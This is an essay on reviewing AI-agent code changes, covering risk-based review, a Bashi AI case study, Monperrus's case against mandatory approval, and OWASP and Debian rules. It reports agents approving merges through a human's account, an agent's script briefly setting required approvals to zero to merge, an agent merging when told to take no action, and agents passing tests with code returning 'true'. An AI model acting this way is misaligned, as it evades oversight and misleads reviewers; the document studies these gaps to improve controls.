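If 10% of an agent's changes are wrong, a person should read only the changes in the last row. Harjot Gill of CodeRabbit recommends a similar rule to Kerner: an engineer who owns the area should review changes to payments, access rights, database structure or interfaces that other programs use, whoever wrote the changes. Gill says most of CodeRabbit's low-risk changes go out without human review, but he gives no figures on how many cause problems. Guidance from Defra, the UK's environment department, requires a second reviewer for security-critical code.

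Such rules depend on recognising a risky change. The earlier change that made the shipping function return "Free" looked like a small display fix, but it crashed the invoicing program. In the LeadDev survey, 68% of respondents said reviewers don't consistently know which changes need closer scrutiny. OWASP warns that agents often edit files unrelated to the request, including build settings, and that reviewers focused on the request overlook these edits. A team should therefore judge a change's risk by the files it touches as well as its description.

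A team can also check its rules for classifying changes as low-risk by having people review a random sample of those changes. If the reviewers catch every error in the sample and find none in 100 changes, the error rate among low-risk changes is probably below 3%. Showing that the rate is below 1% requires about 300 changes with no errors.

### An approval record that hides who decided

Requiring approval helps only if someone actually decides whether to approve. Bashi AI, a company with three engineers that makes credit-analysis software, was preparing for an audit of its security controls. Its technical lead, Manji, ran many Claude Code sessions at once, which wrote, reviewed and merged changes mostly through Manji's own GitHub account. The company set GitHub to block any merge into the main branch without passing tests and an approval from an account other than the author's.

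From 3 to 16 October 2026, all 263 merges into the main branch, excluding automatic library updates, met this rule. Manji compared GitHub's records with saved transcripts of the agents' sessions and found that for 71 of the merges (27%), the only valid approval was one an agent had submitted through Manji's account. In 57 of those 71, the change itself also showed signs of an agent's involvement. In GitHub, these looked like one person approving another's work.

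Manji decided whether to approve some of the 71 merges and left the others to the agents, but kept no record of which was which. Agents also helped with some of the other 192 merges. One engineer used them to read diffs, run tests and draft reviews, then checked their findings before approving.

The agents' access also let them change the approval rules. On 29 September, before the strict period began, an agent's script set the number of required approvals to zero, merged a pull request and restored the rule ten seconds later. In August, an agent told to do research and take no action had merged two pull requests.

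Engineers' approvals could also mislead. One engineer approved two changes on the condition that someone first fix a figure that would otherwise pass as valid. GitHub has no conditional approval, so it counted both as ordinary approvals, and the changes were merged without the fix. An engineer who wants something fixed before the merge should request changes instead of approving.

Manji recommends giving agents their own accounts and counting only approvals from a list of human code owners. Agents could still comment, but only people would be able to change the protection settings. Three days after the study ended, the company had not made these changes. The case covers one small team, and Manji directed the agents and wrote the paper with AI help. But the same gap can arise wherever agents use people's accounts. Companies differ in how much authority they give model reviewers. Manji notes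 that GitHub has let Copilot's approvals count towards the required number since September 2026, while Anthropic's review agents comment on nearly every internal pull request but do not approve any.

### Whether a person must approve

Monperrus argues that people should no longer have to approve routine changes. When agents write the code and people must review it, he says, reviewers approve whatever looks right and passes its tests, and the review queue grows as agents produce more code. He proposes that agents review the code, while people specify what they want and step in when an agent's confidence is low or a change is risky.

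The paper argues more convincingly against rushed human review than for the replacement it proposes. It reports no new experiment, and its main evidence that agents are capable is their SWE-bench scores, which measure whether patches pass tests. The maintainers in METR's study would have merged only about half of the patches that passed. The paper also calls agent reviews deterministic, although repeated runs of the same model can differ. At the firms Chen and Stratton studied, reviewers left more comments per change after the firms began using agents, so human review has not become a formality everywhere.

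StrongDM, which makes software that controls access to company systems, uses a more radical version of the idea. McCarthy (2026) writes in *Software Factories And The Agentic Moment* that the company's rules forbid people to write or review code. Early on, agents passed narrow tests with code that just returned "true". The team now writes scenarios that describe how someone would use the product from start to finish, and often keeps them outside the codebase so that agents cannot rewrite them to fit the code. It also built copies of outside services such as Jira and Slack, which let it run thousands of scenarios an hour. A language model helps judge what share of the runs would satisfy the user. McCarthy gives no figures on how many defects reach customers.

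*Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?*, an undated essay from Stanford Law School, argues that the AI writing the code and the AI judging it may share blind spots. Careful specification can partly address this problem. For example, if a person specifies that an order of three €20 shirts must ship free, a program can check the result without using a model.

Unwritten requirements are harder to deal with. Monperrus would leave changes that depend on them to people, but a team can't pick out those changes if nobody notices that a requirement is missing. A human reviewer might remember the shop's refund rule, but only if the right person reviews the change and is alert that day. If someone remembers the rule once and writes a scenario for it, the scenario checks the rule every time it runs.

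In the essay, Monperrus also warns that nobody will understand such software well enough to repair it when it fails. He suggests that agents write explanations at merge time and that teams use pair programming and mentoring to keep their shared knowledge. It is an open question whether people would learn as much that way as by reviewing code.

Rules that make humans responsible for AI-generated code vary in strictness. OWASP's guidance requires a developer to review, understand and approve every AI-generated change before the merge, and does not accept a model's approval as a substitute. Debian, a volunteer project that produces a free operating system, chose a looser rule in an August 2026 vote. Its *General Resolution* (2026) neither endorses nor prohibits AI tools. Under the resolution, contributors should understand, review and test their own AI-assisted work, and they are accountable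 for it. Disclosure is voluntary. The resolution does not require a second person's approval, although Newman and colleagues describe Debian as requiring human review of all pull requests.

Critics of mandatory approval can argue that people often approve code they don't fully understand. In the LeadDev survey, 58% of respondents said they understand the intent of AI-generated changes but not every detail, and another 11% said they mostly check that the code runs and passes its tests. If a team requires approval for every change without making time for it, people will approve code they have not understood.

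A team can follow OWASP's rule by merging fewer changes. This gives up some of the speed agents offer, but some of the unmerged changes are ones nobody had time to understand. Debian's approach leaves the checking to contributors, so the capacity to check grows with their number. However, a contributor who misunderstood the task may misjudge the result in the same way, so a second reader is still valuable for risky changes.

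Monperrus also keeps human approval for high-risk and regulated code, so his disagreement with OWASP is mainly about routine changes. A company could test whether those need human approval by randomly assigning its low-risk changes to approval by models alone or by a person, then counting how many in each group need a fix within a few months. It would need about 1,900 changes in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 4% to 6%. A company that merges 1,000 low-risk changes a month would have enough after about four months.
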